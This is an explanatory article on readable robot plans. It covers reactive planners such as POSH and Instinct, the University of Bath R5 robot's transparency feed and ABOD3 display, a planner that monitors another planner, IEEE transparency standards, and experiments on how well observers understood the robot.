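# Robots whose plans can be read: symbolic action selection shown as text, graphics and speech

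## How robots choose actions, and what it takes to make the choice readable

Action selection is the part of a robot's control program that determines what the robot does next. In some robots, it follows a plan made of named goals (such as "explore"), conditions ("object within 30 centimetres") and steps ("turn left"). People chose these names, so other people can read them, and while the robot works, software can present them as a text log, a diagram that highlights the active step, or speech. Other robots run on trained neural networks, whose inner workings have no such names.

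The names matter because an onlooker can learn rather little from movement alone. Suppose a small wheeled robot drives towards a cardboard box, stops, waits two seconds and turns left. The box may have caused the stop and the turn, as the onlooker will probably guess, but so could a low battery, a false echo in a distance sensor, or a timer that happened to end a stretch of exploring at that moment. The robot may also have been searching for a person and have finished checking the box. Each of these causes leads to different behaviour at the next box, so an onlooker who guesses the wrong cause will wrongly predict what the robot does there.

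In *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, Wortham and Theodorou (2017) point out that as a robot's reasoning grows more complex, even its designers struggle to debug it from observable behaviour. They suggest that people without technical knowledge draw on science fiction or assume the robot has human-like motives. They also describe a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds in an American community hospital, where some staff mistook correct robot behaviour for errors, and nurses kept asking whether the robots were supposed to act as they did or someone had made a mistake.

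### From Shakey to layered control

How much a robot can report depends on how its program chooses actions, and roboticists have changed their minds more than once about how it should choose them. Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed between 1966 and 1972, worked from an explicit plan. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, a collection drawn from the project's technical reports, describes a system of five levels. The vehicle and its radio links formed the lowest level. The next level contained low-level actions such as ROLL and TILT, and the one above it contained a library of intermediate-level actions such as PUSH and GO TO, which had their own features for perception and error correction. A planning program called STRIPS took a task statement and produced a sequence of these preprogrammed actions (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). An executive program,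 PLANEX, then started the actions and monitored their progress. The whole system relied on one model of the world, a data structure that the other routines could read and change. Engineers call this order of work sense-model-plan-act.

Such a plan is easy to read. The system could store the sequence in a triangular table with the expected effects of each action, which recorded the purpose of each step. The table could show, for example, that the robot went to the door because it had to be there for the next action. Keeping the model accurate was difficult, so SRI's researchers gave Shakey a world of specially built blocks and wedges, painted red, grey or white, and chose floor tiles with no markings that the camera could detect.

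Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected to the chain because a builder needs a working version of every link before the robot can run, and changing one link may force changes in its neighbours. Brooks divided the problem by behaviour instead. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and so on up to level 7, which reasons about how objects behave. The builder completes and debugs level 0 first, then adds level 1 on top without altering level 0. A higher layer can suppress signals in a lower one and substitute its own, so Brooks called the design a subsumption architecture. If the higher layer produces nothing in time, the lower one still yields sensible behaviour. The robot wandered around ordinary laboratory areas and machine rooms, as Brooks refused to build an artificial environment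 for it.

When the robot meets the cardboard box, Brooks's module for avoiding obstacles treats every point that the sonar finds as the source of a repulsive force, which weakens with the square of the distance. The module combines these forces with a force towards the current heading and, if the result is large enough, sends a command to follow it. A true answer to "why did it turn left?" would therefore have to give this sum of forces and say whether a signal from a higher layer overrode it. The modules share no memory, no layer has a central controller within it, and messages between modules often get lost. A programmer could log the modules' states, but no single component holds the reason for the turn. Brooks assumed from the start that complex behaviour may merely reflect a complex environment, and that the complexity may be something an observer ascribes to the robot.

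Subsumption allowed for planning (level 3 plans routes, and level 6 plans changes to the world), and later designers combined the two traditions. A layered architecture separates the choice of what to do from the routines that sense and move. The planner works with symbols. Beneath it, a behaviour library holds skills such as turning or scanning, each running its own fast loop between sensors and motors. The planner calls a skill by name, and the skill returns a status of succeeded, failed or still running. Many designs add a layer between the planner and the library to manage the order of the calls.

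This boundary is a natural place to collect a readable report because everything that crosses it has a name. But the report can only include what crosses the boundary. If a wheel slips during "turn left", the report will show the call and perhaps its failure, but not the slip.

### Plans, trees and trained networks

Several notations can fill the planner's place, and they give different kinds of reason for the same turn.

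People write a reactive plan in advance, and a program called the reactive planner rechecks it many times a second to pick the step that fits the present situation. In the POSH format (short for Parallel Ordered Slipstack Hierarchy), which Joanna Bryson developed, the top-level goals are called drives. Each drive has a priority and a releaser, the set of sensed conditions that must hold before the drive may act. Below each drive, a hierarchy of smaller plan elements leads down to single actions. When an exploring robot reaches a box, the releaser of its high-priority "avoid obstacle" drive becomes true, and that drive takes over from "explore". The robot turns because of a present condition, and the plan does not predict where it will be ten steps later.

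A behaviour tree arranges conditions, actions and control nodes in a tree, which the program traverses repeatedly. Two common control nodes are the sequence, which runs its branches in order until one fails, and the fallback, which tries its branches in order until one succeeds. At the box, the branch "if the path is clear, drive forward" fails because the path is blocked, so the fallback tries "turn left". Behaviour trees are closely related to reactive plans, but they use the order of branches where a POSH plan uses the priorities of its drives.

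A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores what it currently treats as true (beliefs) and what it is to achieve (desires, or goals). It compares the two, selects a suitable plan from a library and commits to it (the intention). A BDI robot might add the belief "corridor blocked", drop its plan for the corridor and adopt one that leads through the hall, in which case its reason for turning is the new belief together with its goal.

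PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action, and its effects, which hold afterwards. STRIPS described actions in much the same way. A separate program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. If "move from A to B" requires a clear path and the box blocks it, the program may return a route through C. The robot often takes a step because a later one depends on it, as when it goes to C because a later action has to start there.

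A learned controller gets its behaviour from training a neural network, and nobody writes a plan. One current type, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. A robot controlled this way may also turn left at the box, but the turn results from arithmetic on a very large number of weights, none of which an engineer has labelled "obstacle". Any explanation in words has to be generated separately, for example by a second program that summarises the network's behaviour or by the network itself.

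### Traces, answers and accounts

A robot with a readable plan can show people its decisions as it makes them, answer questions about them, or explain them afterward, and these need different mechanisms.

To provide a live trace, the robot sends out plan events as they happen in a stream called a transparency feed. The main problem is the number of events. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, note that a reactive planner may make thousands of calls a minute to the elements of its plan, which is hard to convey through speech alone. They recommend a diagram of the plan in which elements blink as the planner calls them. Users should be able to choose the level of detail, since a developer may need individual actions and sensor values, while another user sees only the drives. In support, they cite a 2009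 study by Tullio and colleagues, in which people without a technical background could grasp basic ideas of machine learning but neither understood nor retained information from sensors. Theodorou and colleagues knew of no earlier study that compared visual with spoken presentation. Researchers at the University of Bath, where all three worked, used the small R5 robot to study how such displays affect observers.

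An explanation answers a question about behaviour in terms that the questioner can follow. The latest entry in the trace may be enough to answer "Why did you stop?" Answering "Why did you turn left and not right?" takes a contrastive explanation, which requires information about the option the robot did not take. A record of executed steps lacks that information. A hypothetical question requires still more, because the program has to work through its plan for a situation that has not occurred. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a draft transparency standard, gives the example of a care robot's user asking what it would do if she fell down.

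Narration is an account, given afterwards, of what the robot did and in what order, and it can only be as good as the stored record. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the example of driverless cars with simple event data recorders, from which investigators could tell what had gone wrong but not why. To explain why a robot acted as it did, the control program has to log the reasons for each action as well as the sensor readings and motor commands. According to Winfield and colleagues, that requires access to internal processes that a robot's programming interface would not normally expose.

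### Understood, trusted, faithful

People may understand such a report, and it may change how much they trust the robot, whether or not the report is faithful. A report is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the action. Researchers test understanding by scoring how well an observer's description of the robot matches its real goals and behaviour (mental model accuracy). Trust is the observer's readiness to rely on the robot.

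The robot at the box shows that a report's clarity, its faithfulness and people's trust in the robot can vary separately. If a low battery stopped the robot, but a programmer had attached the sentence "I have seen an obstacle" to every stop, onlookers would understand the report at once and might well trust the robot more. The report would still be false, and it would mislead them when the robot halted on an open floor. A raw feed of hundreds of element numbers and status codes a second would be faithful, but hardly anyone except the programmer could use it. A display reading "battery low; three of the last ten attempts to recharge failed" would be both faithful and clear, and a sensible person would rely on the robot less after reading it.

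Lower trust is the right outcome in that last case. Theodorou and colleagues describe calibrated trust as relying on a system within its capabilities while being aware of its limits. They cite a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's failures helped participants judge when they could depend on it. But Winfield and colleagues mention a study in which explanatory tools made people over-confident in a model. They add that turning a log into an explanation introduces the system's own interpretation, which may contain new errors.

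Some users may not need a faithful account. Wortham and Theodorou observe that one agent's picture of another's mind need not be accurate so long as it predicts behaviour. They also hypothesise that a companion robot becomes less useful to its owner once its workings are plain, though experiments had yet to test this. Someone repairing the robot or investigating an accident needs more than a picture that predicts well in ordinary conditions, because it may fail in the conditions that caused the trouble.

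A written plan makes it easier for a robot to report its choices faithfully, provided that the report comes from the same structure that selects the action. A faithful report can still be wrong about the world. If a false echo triggers the "avoid obstacle" drive, "avoiding an obstacle" faithfully describes the program's choice even though there is no obstacle.

### From a principle to a standard

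British researchers included a demand for transparency in an early set of rules for robotics. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities convened a group from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. The group's five principles went online in 2011 and appeared formally in *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). The fourth principle is that robots are manufactured artefacts and that nobody should design them deceptively to exploit vulnerable users; "instead their machine nature should be transparent". The commentary describes one such abuse, in which a user grows attached to a robot toy and the manufacturer then claims that the toy has needs that cost the family money. Boden and colleagues wanted owners to be able to "lift the curtain", and they found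 this rule the hardest of the five to phrase.

The principle thus concerns what a robot is, and barely covers why it takes a particular action, such as turning left. Theodorou and colleagues noticed that online technical documentation might satisfy it, which leaves the user to find and understand the documents. They also considered narrower definitions from the research literature, some of which equated transparency with reporting a system's reliability. Kim and Hinds had a robot alert people when it detected abnormal behaviour in itself. Theodorou and colleagues objected that this could replace one black box with another, since a robot may not recognise its own misbehaviour. On their definition, a robot is transparent to inspection if the end user can request accurate interpretations of its capabilities, its goals and its progress towards them, its sensory inputs and its reliability, along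 with reports of unexpected events, in a form that people can understand. *Why is my robot behaving like that?* (Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, 2016), an earlier workshop version, also called transparency an "always-on mechanism", which fits a live trace, while the definition based on requests fits a robot that answers questions.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has since turned transparency into requirements that an assessor can check. The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe defines transparency as the transfer of honest information, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, to a given group of people in a form meaningful to them. Explainability is the part accessible to non-experts. The draft grades systems from 0 to 5 separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.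 For users of robots, level 1 requires a manual, level 2 an interactive visualisation or simulation, level 3 a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 one that answers "what would you do if…?" Level 5 is undefined. For investigators, the levels rise from a recording of the robot's surroundings, through logs of sensor inputs and motor outputs, to logs of high-level decisions, then of the reasons for them, and finally to tools that display the log. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues considered the question-answering levels beyond the state of the art in robotics. The published standard, IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), specifies what an assessor must be able to find in a system but leaves the designer to decide how to build it. The board approved it on 8 December 2021, and it was published on 4 March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It was still active, with no newer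 edition, in August 2026.

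## The Instinct planner, which reports each step, and a second planner that watches it

A low-cost robot at the University of Bath was sending a log of its decisions to a laptop five years before the IEEE approved its transparency standard. The robot, called R5 after the Rover 5 tracked platform under it, runs a reactive planner named Instinct. Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson presented the planner at a London workshop in June 2016 (*Instinct*, 2016) and described it more fully in a journal article with the same short title (*Instinct*, 2019).

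Instinct adapts Bryson's POSH format for processors with very little memory. Bryson took the idea of drives from Niko Tinbergen and other ethologists, who studied how animals such as gulls and sticklebacks choose their actions. Learning and natural selection improve an animal's reactive plan, but in Bryson's method a person does most of this work by watching the robot, finding the fault and editing the plan. The log helps that person find the fault.

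### The parts of the R5

The R5's software runs partly on the robot and partly on a server, connected by wifi. On the robot, a sensor model supplies the values that the plan can test. These are the distance travelled, the current drawn by the motors, and readings from infrared sensors at the corners, an ultrasonic range finder on a moving head, and a passive infrared (PIR) sensor that responds to body heat. The robot's internal state holds what it has to remember, such as how far it has driven since it last found a person.

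The reactive planner works through the plan using this information. It selects an action by calling one of the skills in the behaviour library. These range from simple skills, such as stopping the motors, to more complex ones, such as turning towards the clearest path or scanning for a person with the head. A plan manager handles the plan, and a plan monitor records what happens to each plan element and sends the record to the server.

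The server is a Java program that stores the record and sends commands back. A designer can upload a new plan or alter the current one while the robot is driving, without reprogramming it. The robot also keeps its plan in permanent memory, and the planner rebuilds the plan from there at start-up.

### The elements of a plan

An action is the smallest element of an Instinct plan. It calls one skill and can pass it a number, so the same turning skill can turn the robot 30 or 90 degrees. A turn takes much longer than a plan cycle, which is one pass of the planner through the plan. A skill that is still running therefore returns "in progress" immediately, so the planner can start its next cycle and switch to a more urgent drive before the turn ends.

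An action pattern, AP = [α₀, …, αₖ], is a fixed sequence of actions with no sensing in between. Wortham and colleagues give the example of an agent that always shouts and moves its hand upwards when it touches something hot. The pattern succeeds only if every action succeeds. While it runs, the planner ignores sensory input at the level directly above the pattern, as in a reflex, so a designer should not put slow actions in a pattern.

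A competence, C = [c₀, …, cⱼ], is a small reactive plan in its own right. Each of its elements is a tuple of four entries:

c = [π, ρ, α, η]

Here π is the element's priority, and ρ is its precondition, a set of sensed conditions that either release or inhibit it. The child node, α, is what the element triggers, which can be an action, an action pattern or another competence. η is the number of times the child may fail before the competence ignores it for the rest of the cycle. Retries are useful because a noisy sensor or a slipping wheel can make a correct step fail once.

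The highest-priority element is the competence's goal, so the plan lists its steps from last to first. Suppose a competence for finding a person has three elements. The top one signals "found" if the heat sensor has responded twice, the middle one flashes a light if the head points at a heat source, and the bottom one turns the head and has no precondition. At first only the bottom element can run. Once the head points at a heat source, the planner flashes the light. If the person then steps aside, the planner goes back to turning the head, and the designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for this.

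Instinct also lets a designer give several elements the same priority and specify whether all of them must succeed or only one. Wortham and colleagues took this idea from behaviour trees, because the original POSH format made it awkward to try several methods until one worked.

A drive has five entries:

D = [π, ρ, α, A, v]

The first three work much as they do in a competence element, except that ρ is now the releaser. A links the drive to the root of the plan, and v limits how often the drive may run. The root is the drive collection, DC = [g, D₀, …, Dᵢ], which gives control to the highest-priority drive whose releaser holds. Wortham and colleagues do not define g. Only one drive can be active in a cycle, but every drive keeps its place in its part of the plan, so a robot can switch between two drives from cycle to cycle and make progress on both.

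To keep its place in the plan, each drive, competence and action pattern stores a number called a Runtime Element ID. The number identifies the action in progress or, if that action has succeeded, the next step. On the drive's next cycle, the planner checks that the releasers still hold and then goes straight to that element. If a check or an action fails, the planner clears the number and the drive starts again from the top. Storing the number avoids a full search of the plan on every cycle and keeps the robot at a task once it has begun.

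### Several cycles beside a cardboard box

The R5's task is to search a space for people, as a robot might after a building collapses or in a commercial cold store. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) lists the robot's six drives, shown here in the same order. The priorities in the last column are illustrative.

| Drive | Releaser | What the robot does | Priority |
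|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | An obstacle is close, and the robot is not busy confirming a human | Shuts down for a fixed time to save the battery | Starts at 1, gains 1 every 5 seconds |
| Protect Motors | The motor current reaches a threshold | Stops, signals for help and waits | 50 |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving and its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles | 40 |
| Detect Human | The robot has gone a set distance since the last confirmed human, an obstacle is near, and the PIR sensor detects heat | Moves and shows coloured lights so that a person will move about in front of it | 30 |
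| Emergency Avoid | The corner sensors detect infrared light reflected from a near obstacle | Reverses a little, then turns left or right by a fixed angle | 20 |
| Roam | The robot is not sleeping | Drives about, steering and adjusting its speed by the ultrasonic scan | 10 |

Sleep comes first in the list although its priority starts very low, because the priority rises steadily until the robot has slept. Its releaser requires a nearby obstacle so that nobody trips over a sleeping robot in the middle of the floor. An earlier paper, *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), describes the same drives but does not mention the condition about confirming a human.

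Suppose the R5 runs eight cycles a second and approaches a cardboard box twice. The next table shows selected cycles, with the priorities at each moment in brackets. The times and the wording of the trace are illustrative.

| Time (ms) | Drives whose releasers hold | Illustrative trace |
|---|---|---|
| 30000 | Moving So Look (40), Roam (10) | Moving So Look: execution. Start head scan: success |
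| 30125 | Roam (10) | Roam: execution. Drive forward: in progress |
| 30250 | Emergency Avoid (20), Roam (10), Sleep (7) | Emergency Avoid: execution. Reverse: in progress |
| 31000 | Emergency Avoid (20), Roam (10), Sleep (7) | Emergency Avoid: execution. Reverse: success |
| 31125 | Emergency Avoid (20), Roam (10), Sleep (7) | Emergency Avoid: execution. Turn: in progress |
| 144000 | Detect Human (30), Sleep (29.8), Roam (10) | Detect Human: execution. Show lights: in progress |
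| 146000 | Detect Human (30), Roam (10) | Detect Human: execution. Show lights: in progress |
| 150000 | Sleep (31), Emergency Avoid (20), Roam (10) | Sleep: execution. Shut down: in progress |

At 30 seconds the robot is driving with its head still, so Moving So Look takes one cycle to start the scan. Its releaser then fails, and Roam gets the next cycle. An eighth of a second later the corner sensors detect the box, and Emergency Avoid takes over from Roam. The reversing skill needs six more cycles. In each, the planner uses the stored element ID to return to the same step, and it moves on to the turn only once the skill returns success.

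Reversing weakens the reflection that released the drive, so the releaser might stop being true before the robot has turned. Instinct can prevent this with hysteresis, a margin that keeps a sensed condition true until the reading has moved well past the level at which it became true. A separate margin applies when the planner returns to a task that a more urgent drive interrupted. Wortham and colleagues call this flexible latching and use it to stop a robot from dithering between two drives.

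The robot then crosses open floor for almost two minutes, during which Sleep's priority rises above those of Roam and Emergency Avoid. Sleep does not run, because there is no obstacle nearby to satisfy its releaser. When the robot returns to the box, a person is standing beside it, and Detect Human runs because its priority is a fifth of a point higher than Sleep's. Two seconds later Sleep has the higher priority, but the condition about confirming a human still blocks it. Once the robot has confirmed the person, Sleep runs and the robot shuts down beside the box.

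An onlooker would have seen the robot back away from a box and, two minutes later, stop moving in front of the same box. The trace shows which drive was responsible each time, but it does not fully explain why Emergency Avoid ran instead of Sleep at 30 seconds and Sleep ran instead of Emergency Avoid at 150. That depended on the priority at each moment, and the feed, as Wortham and colleagues describe it, does not report changes of priority. Someone who knows the plan can work out the priority from the elapsed time. For other readers, the designer would have to add it to the log.

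### From callbacks to a readable log

The reports come from six callbacks, functions that the planner calls at set points as it runs. Five report what happened to a plan element: Execution, Success, Failure, Error and In Progress. The sixth, Sense, reports an element's sensor checks. Because the planner makes these calls itself, the record comes from the same process that selects the action. In his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, Wortham calls this record the transparency feed.

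To save memory, the robot identifies every plan element, sense and skill by a number instead of a name. The R5's processor board, an Arduino Mega, has 8 kilobytes of working memory. Each number takes up one byte, which limits the plan to 255 elements. A plan of that size could use at most about 32 bytes per element, and the rest of the program needs memory too. Wortham and colleagues also saved memory in other ways, such as not storing a list of each competence's elements. The planner has to search for them each time, but this took a negligible part of the cycle. On a desktop computer, the same code uses a wider number and supports plans of up to 65,535 elements.

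The names come from the drawing of the plan. Designers used to write POSH plans in a notation resembling the programming language Lisp, or in a special editor. For Instinct, Wortham and colleagues developed the Instinct Visual Design Language (iVDL), in which a designer draws the plan as labelled boxes and connectors in Dia, a free drawing program. A short script then gives each box a unique number and exports the compact plan for the robot and a list for the server that matches numbers to names. For example, when the robot sends an event about element 41, the server looks up the number and writes "Emergency Avoid" in the log.

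The robot adds the elapsed time in milliseconds to each event so that researchers can match the log to a video of the run. The server stores the named events, which can also drive a live picture of the plan, such as the one in the display tool ABOD3. Theodorou (2017) describes the tool in *ABOD3*, and the Bath researchers used it in their experiments with observers.

Reporting slows the planner down. It can run at 20 cycles a second (20 Hz) when every element reports every event, and at up to 40 Hz if the designer switches off some of the reports, which can be done separately for each element. In their experiments, Wortham and colleagues generally ran the R5 at 8 Hz, which they considered enough to control a robot and which leaves less data to process afterwards. The R5 can report everything at that speed. A faster robot with a larger plan would have to run more slowly or report less, and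 a designer who switches off reports to save bandwidth will not know in advance which events an investigator may want.

### A fault between two drives

Wortham and colleagues took a week to design and debug their plan for the R5. During that week, the robot sometimes ran into an obstacle it should have avoided. They could not easily reproduce the collisions, and watching the robot did not reveal the cause. When they watched it alongside the live trace, they quickly found that two drives were interfering with each other.

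They do not say which two. Such a clash could arise if a more urgent drive took cycles from the one that avoids obstacles. If the R5's head jammed, for instance, the robot would be moving without scanning, so the releaser of Moving So Look would be met on every cycle. That drive outranks Emergency Avoid and could keep it from running. The robot would seem to an onlooker not to have detected the box. The trace would show Moving So Look on line after line and no Emergency Avoid, so a designer would check the priorities before the infrared sensors.

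In a case like this, each drive may be correct by itself, so the fault is hard to find by testing drives one at a time. For the same reason, a record of choices was more useful here than a record of sensor readings. The evidence is one episode, reported by the planner's developers, who already knew its plan thoroughly. They did not measure how long the search would have taken with an ordinary debugger or a log of motor commands.

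### A planner that monitors a planner

A program, like a person, can read a record of plan events and act on it. Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *A Role for Action Selection in Consciousness*, gave each of their simulated robots a second Instinct planner that monitored the first. They based the experiment on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's scale of minds. The scale runs from the Darwinian mind, whose behaviour is hardwired by inheritance, to the Gregorian mind, which can reflect on itself using tools such as language. A reactive plan resembles the Darwinian mind because its structure stays the same while it runs. Wortham and Bryson asked whether one such planner monitoring another could do a little of what self-reflection does.

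The robots moved about a walled grid in a simulation called the Instinct Robot World. The first planner's three drives were to explore, to avoid obstacles, and to interact with any other robot on the same square. An interaction stopped a robot for 200 ticks, or simulation time steps. Afterwards, the priority of the interaction drive fell and then gradually recovered.

The second planner received a measure of the first planner's performance from a component called the plan model. It sent its decisions to a plan modifier, which could change settings in the first plan, and had no contact with the grid itself. This arrangement depends on being able to change priorities while a plan is running, a feature added in version 1.1.1 of the planner's code (Wortham, 2016). Wortham and colleagues had proposed the feature for a different purpose. A robot's drive to recharge might have medium priority when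 the battery is half full, but it has to come first when the charge falls to 10 per cent.

If the average time between interactions, taken over three of them, fell below 1000 ticks, the monitor lowered the priority of the interaction drive. It restored the original priority after 1000 ticks. This was meant to keep robots exploring when interactions diverted them too often.

Wortham and Bryson ran the simulation once with the monitor and once without it for populations of 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1000 robots. Each run typically lasted about ten minutes, until the statistics had settled. Robots meet more often in a more crowded world, so the time between interactions fell as the population grew. With 1000 robots, it was 310 ticks without the monitor and 885 with it. As the population rose from 2 to 1000 robots, the share of robots that were moving fell by 60 per cent without the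 monitor and by less than 20 per cent with it.

If the interval runs from the start of one interaction to the start of the next, a robot that stops for 200 ticks in every 310 stands still for about 65 per cent of the time, and one that stops for 200 in every 885 stands still for about 23 per cent. The falls in movement roughly match these figures, so the second graph adds little independent evidence. The average of 885 is still below the monitor's threshold of 1000, probably because the monitor restores the priority after a fixed time and then has to observe more interactions before lowering it again.

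The monitor therefore worked as its designers intended, and it needed little computation. One core of a laptop processor ran 1000 robots, each with two planners, at 70 ticks a second. The results are weaker evidence that the job needed a second planner. Wortham and Bryson compared robots with and without a monitor, but they did not try a single planner whose interaction drive recovered more slowly after each meeting, which might have produced similar figures. They had also predicted that robots with a monitor would do better when the environment changes. The population changed only between runs, so the experiment tested whether one rule suits many environments, but not how quickly the monitor responds to a sudden crowd.

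Wortham and Bryson call the effect real-time learning and contrast it with neural networks, which they describe as typically opaque and trained offline. The monitor's interventions are easy to read because each one changes a named setting in a plan that a person wrote. But "learning" seems too strong a word for them, because the robot goes back to its original priority after 1000 ticks and retains nothing from the episode.

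### From changed priorities to a narrative

Wortham and Bryson also suggest that the "I" in consciousness is "nothing more than an internal introspective narrative". They add that mechanisms arranged in a hierarchy might generate such a narrative by noticing one another's states, decisions and progress towards their objectives. They do not claim that their simulated robots are conscious. They expect the objection that "noticing" is only a metaphor for what the monitor does, and answer that the architecture copies one aspect of how biological consciousness appears to work.

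The experiment offers some support for the part about monitoring. One planner tracked another's progress and adjusted it, and the combination ran stably with up to 1000 robots. But the results have little bearing on narrative, since the second planner produced no account of anything. Its rule took in an average and changed a priority, without using information about the first planner's decisions, such as which drives had competed for a cycle or why one had won.

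Suppose a robot had to say, "I met three others within 1,500 ticks, so I made meetings less important for a while." To give the count and the time, it would need to remember events in order. The desktop version of Instinct already writes a log file for each robot, but the monitor would have to be able to read that file and pick out the few events worth mentioning from thousands. To say "so", the robot would need a record that the low average triggered the change of priority, which means the monitor would have to report its own steps as the first planner does. Another program would then have to turn element names into sentences.

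Even that would produce only a narration for people to read. To count as an inner narrative in Wortham and Bryson's sense, the account would presumably have to be available to the robot and affect its later choices. An experimenter could test for this effect by giving two groups of robots the same monitor, letting only one group store and consult its own account, and comparing their behaviour. If both groups behaved alike, the narrative would be a by-product, and the rule that changes priorities would explain any effect on behaviour.

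Wortham and colleagues mention that argumentation techniques could help a robot like the R5 explain itself to non-specialists in natural language, but they caution that this assumes the plan contains enough information for an explanation. The simulated robots' plan contains an interaction drive with a priority, but the published rules don't include the reason too much company is bad for a robot. The designers wanted to keep the robots exploring, and a narrator could report that reason only if they had written it into the plan.

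### What happens inside a skill

The same gap exists at the lower end of the plan, where the R5's planner passes control to a skill. When Emergency Avoid turns the robot away from a box, the behaviour compares two infrared readings and picks the side that appears less blocked. The example trace contains the entry "Turn: in progress". A reader can use the trace to explain why the robot turned, but not why it turned left rather than right, because that comparison happens inside the skill.

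The log hides sensing in a similar way. Detect Human depends on a heat sensor, and Wortham and colleagues acknowledge that it confirms "a human (or animal)" and is not very accurate. If a large dog walks past, the log may read "Detect Human: success", because the server writes the name the designer typed into the drawing.

Bryson's method allows designers to put some of a robot's intelligence in its skills instead of the planner. A skill can contain a mapping system, a path calculation or a probabilistic model, and Wortham and colleagues expect skills to be considerably complex. The more of the work a designer puts into the skills, the less of the robot's behaviour a reader can understand from the trace. If someone replaced the R5's turning skill with a trained neural network that returned the same statuses, the trace would keep the same format, but nobody could any longer say in plain terms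 how the robot chooses which way to turn.

A designer can make more of the process visible by dividing a skill into smaller ones. If turning left and turning right were separate actions, each with its own sensed condition, the log would record which condition held. Each division uses some of the 255 elements and sends more events over the wifi link, so on a robot as small as the R5 the designer has to decide which choices people are likely to ask about.

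## What observers understood when the R5 robot showed or spoke its plan

The Bath researchers could trace a fault to two competing drives because they had written the plan, but someone who meets the R5 by chance does not even know that it has drives. Earlier studies of transparency had concentrated on people who worked together with a robot, so Wortham and colleagues designed two experiments around chance encounters. They wanted to know whether a live picture of the plan would help untrained observers describe what the robot was doing and why.

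### How ABOD3 draws the plan

The picture came from ABOD3, a revised version of an editor for POSH plans that Steve Gray and Simon Jones built. ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree, with the drives near the root and their competences, action patterns and actions branching below. It can play back a stored log in sync with a video of the same run, or take the transparency feed directly from the robot.

*Robots That Make Sense* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and Wortham, 2019) describes how the tree changes as the robot runs. When the planner calls an element, its box lights up, glowing more brightly the more often the element has been called recently, and then dims over an interval that the user can set. The slow dimming makes brief events visible. The planner runs eight cycles a second, and a drive such as Moving So Look may have control for just one of them, so without the dimming its box would be lit for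 only an eighth of a second.

The glow can also show that two parts of a plan keep interrupting or cancelling each other, because both boxes stay bright. It is less useful for working out the order of events. Two bright boxes may mean that two drives are alternating or that one has just taken over from the other, and a designer has to check the log to tell which.

ABOD3's users can hide any part of the tree. For the experiments, Wortham and colleagues hid almost everything below the six drives for clarity. The R5's full plan has so many elements that the labels are illegible when it is all shown at once, and most of the hidden boxes would have flickered as single actions started and finished. Observers could see that Detect Human was active, but not the separate movements and light signals inside it. They mostly had to work out from the scene what had triggered Detect Human.

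### A five-minute video and a robot in a pen

In the video experiment, the R5 drove around a pen containing various objects, and a researcher interacted with it. Two cameras filmed from the ends of the pen and a third from a post on the robot, and the researchers combined the three views into a film of about five minutes. They recruited 45 people and asked them by email about their age, gender, education and experience with computers, programming and robots. The researchers then divided the participants into two groups that were as similar as possible, giving priority to the number of programmers and the balance of men and women. One group of 22 watched only the film, while the other 23 watched the same film with the ABOD3 display.

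Afterwards, the participants said whether the robot was thinking, rated its intelligence from 1 to 5, picked their feelings about it from a list, and said whether they understood what it was trying to do. They also answered four questions in their own words:

- What is the robot's task?
- Why does it stop every so often?
- Why do its lights flash?
- What is the person doing?

One researcher compared the written answers with the robot's actual drives and behaviours, and gave each answer 0 points if it was wrong or missing, 1 if it was partly accurate and 2 if it was accurate. The researcher did not know who had written an answer or which film that person had seen, and did not expect any special vocabulary. A participant's mental model accuracy is the sum of their points.

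The question about stopping turned out to be ambiguous. It referred to the Sleep drive, during which the robot stands still with its lights off, but some participants thought it meant the short pauses in which the robot scans ahead. Only one person understood it as intended. The researchers left the question out, so the highest possible score was 6.

The second experiment took place over three days at At-Bristol, a science centre, where visitors sat beside a pen containing the R5, a yellow rubber duck, a blue bucket and other obstacles. They watched for at least three minutes while researchers interacted with the robot, and filled in the same questionnaire on paper afterwards. A large monitor at the front of the pen showed the live plan during some periods and was off during others. Of the 55 adults in the results, 28 saw only the robot and 27 also saw the display. This time the question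 about stopping specified "when all its lights go out". Six people answered it correctly, and the researchers included it in the analysis.

The table gives the main results, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Video alone | Video with display | Robot alone | Robot with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Mental model accuracy (printed range 0–6) | 1.86 (1.42) | 3.39 (2.08) | 1.89 (1.40) | 3.52 (2.10) |
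| Said they understood the objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 (0.88) | 2.74 (1.07) | 2.96 (1.18) | 3.15 (1.18) |

The display raised accuracy by about one and a half points in both experiments. Differences this large would be rare if the display had no effect (unpaired t-test, t(43) = 2.86, p = 0.0065 for the video; t = 3.39, p = 0.0013 for the science centre).

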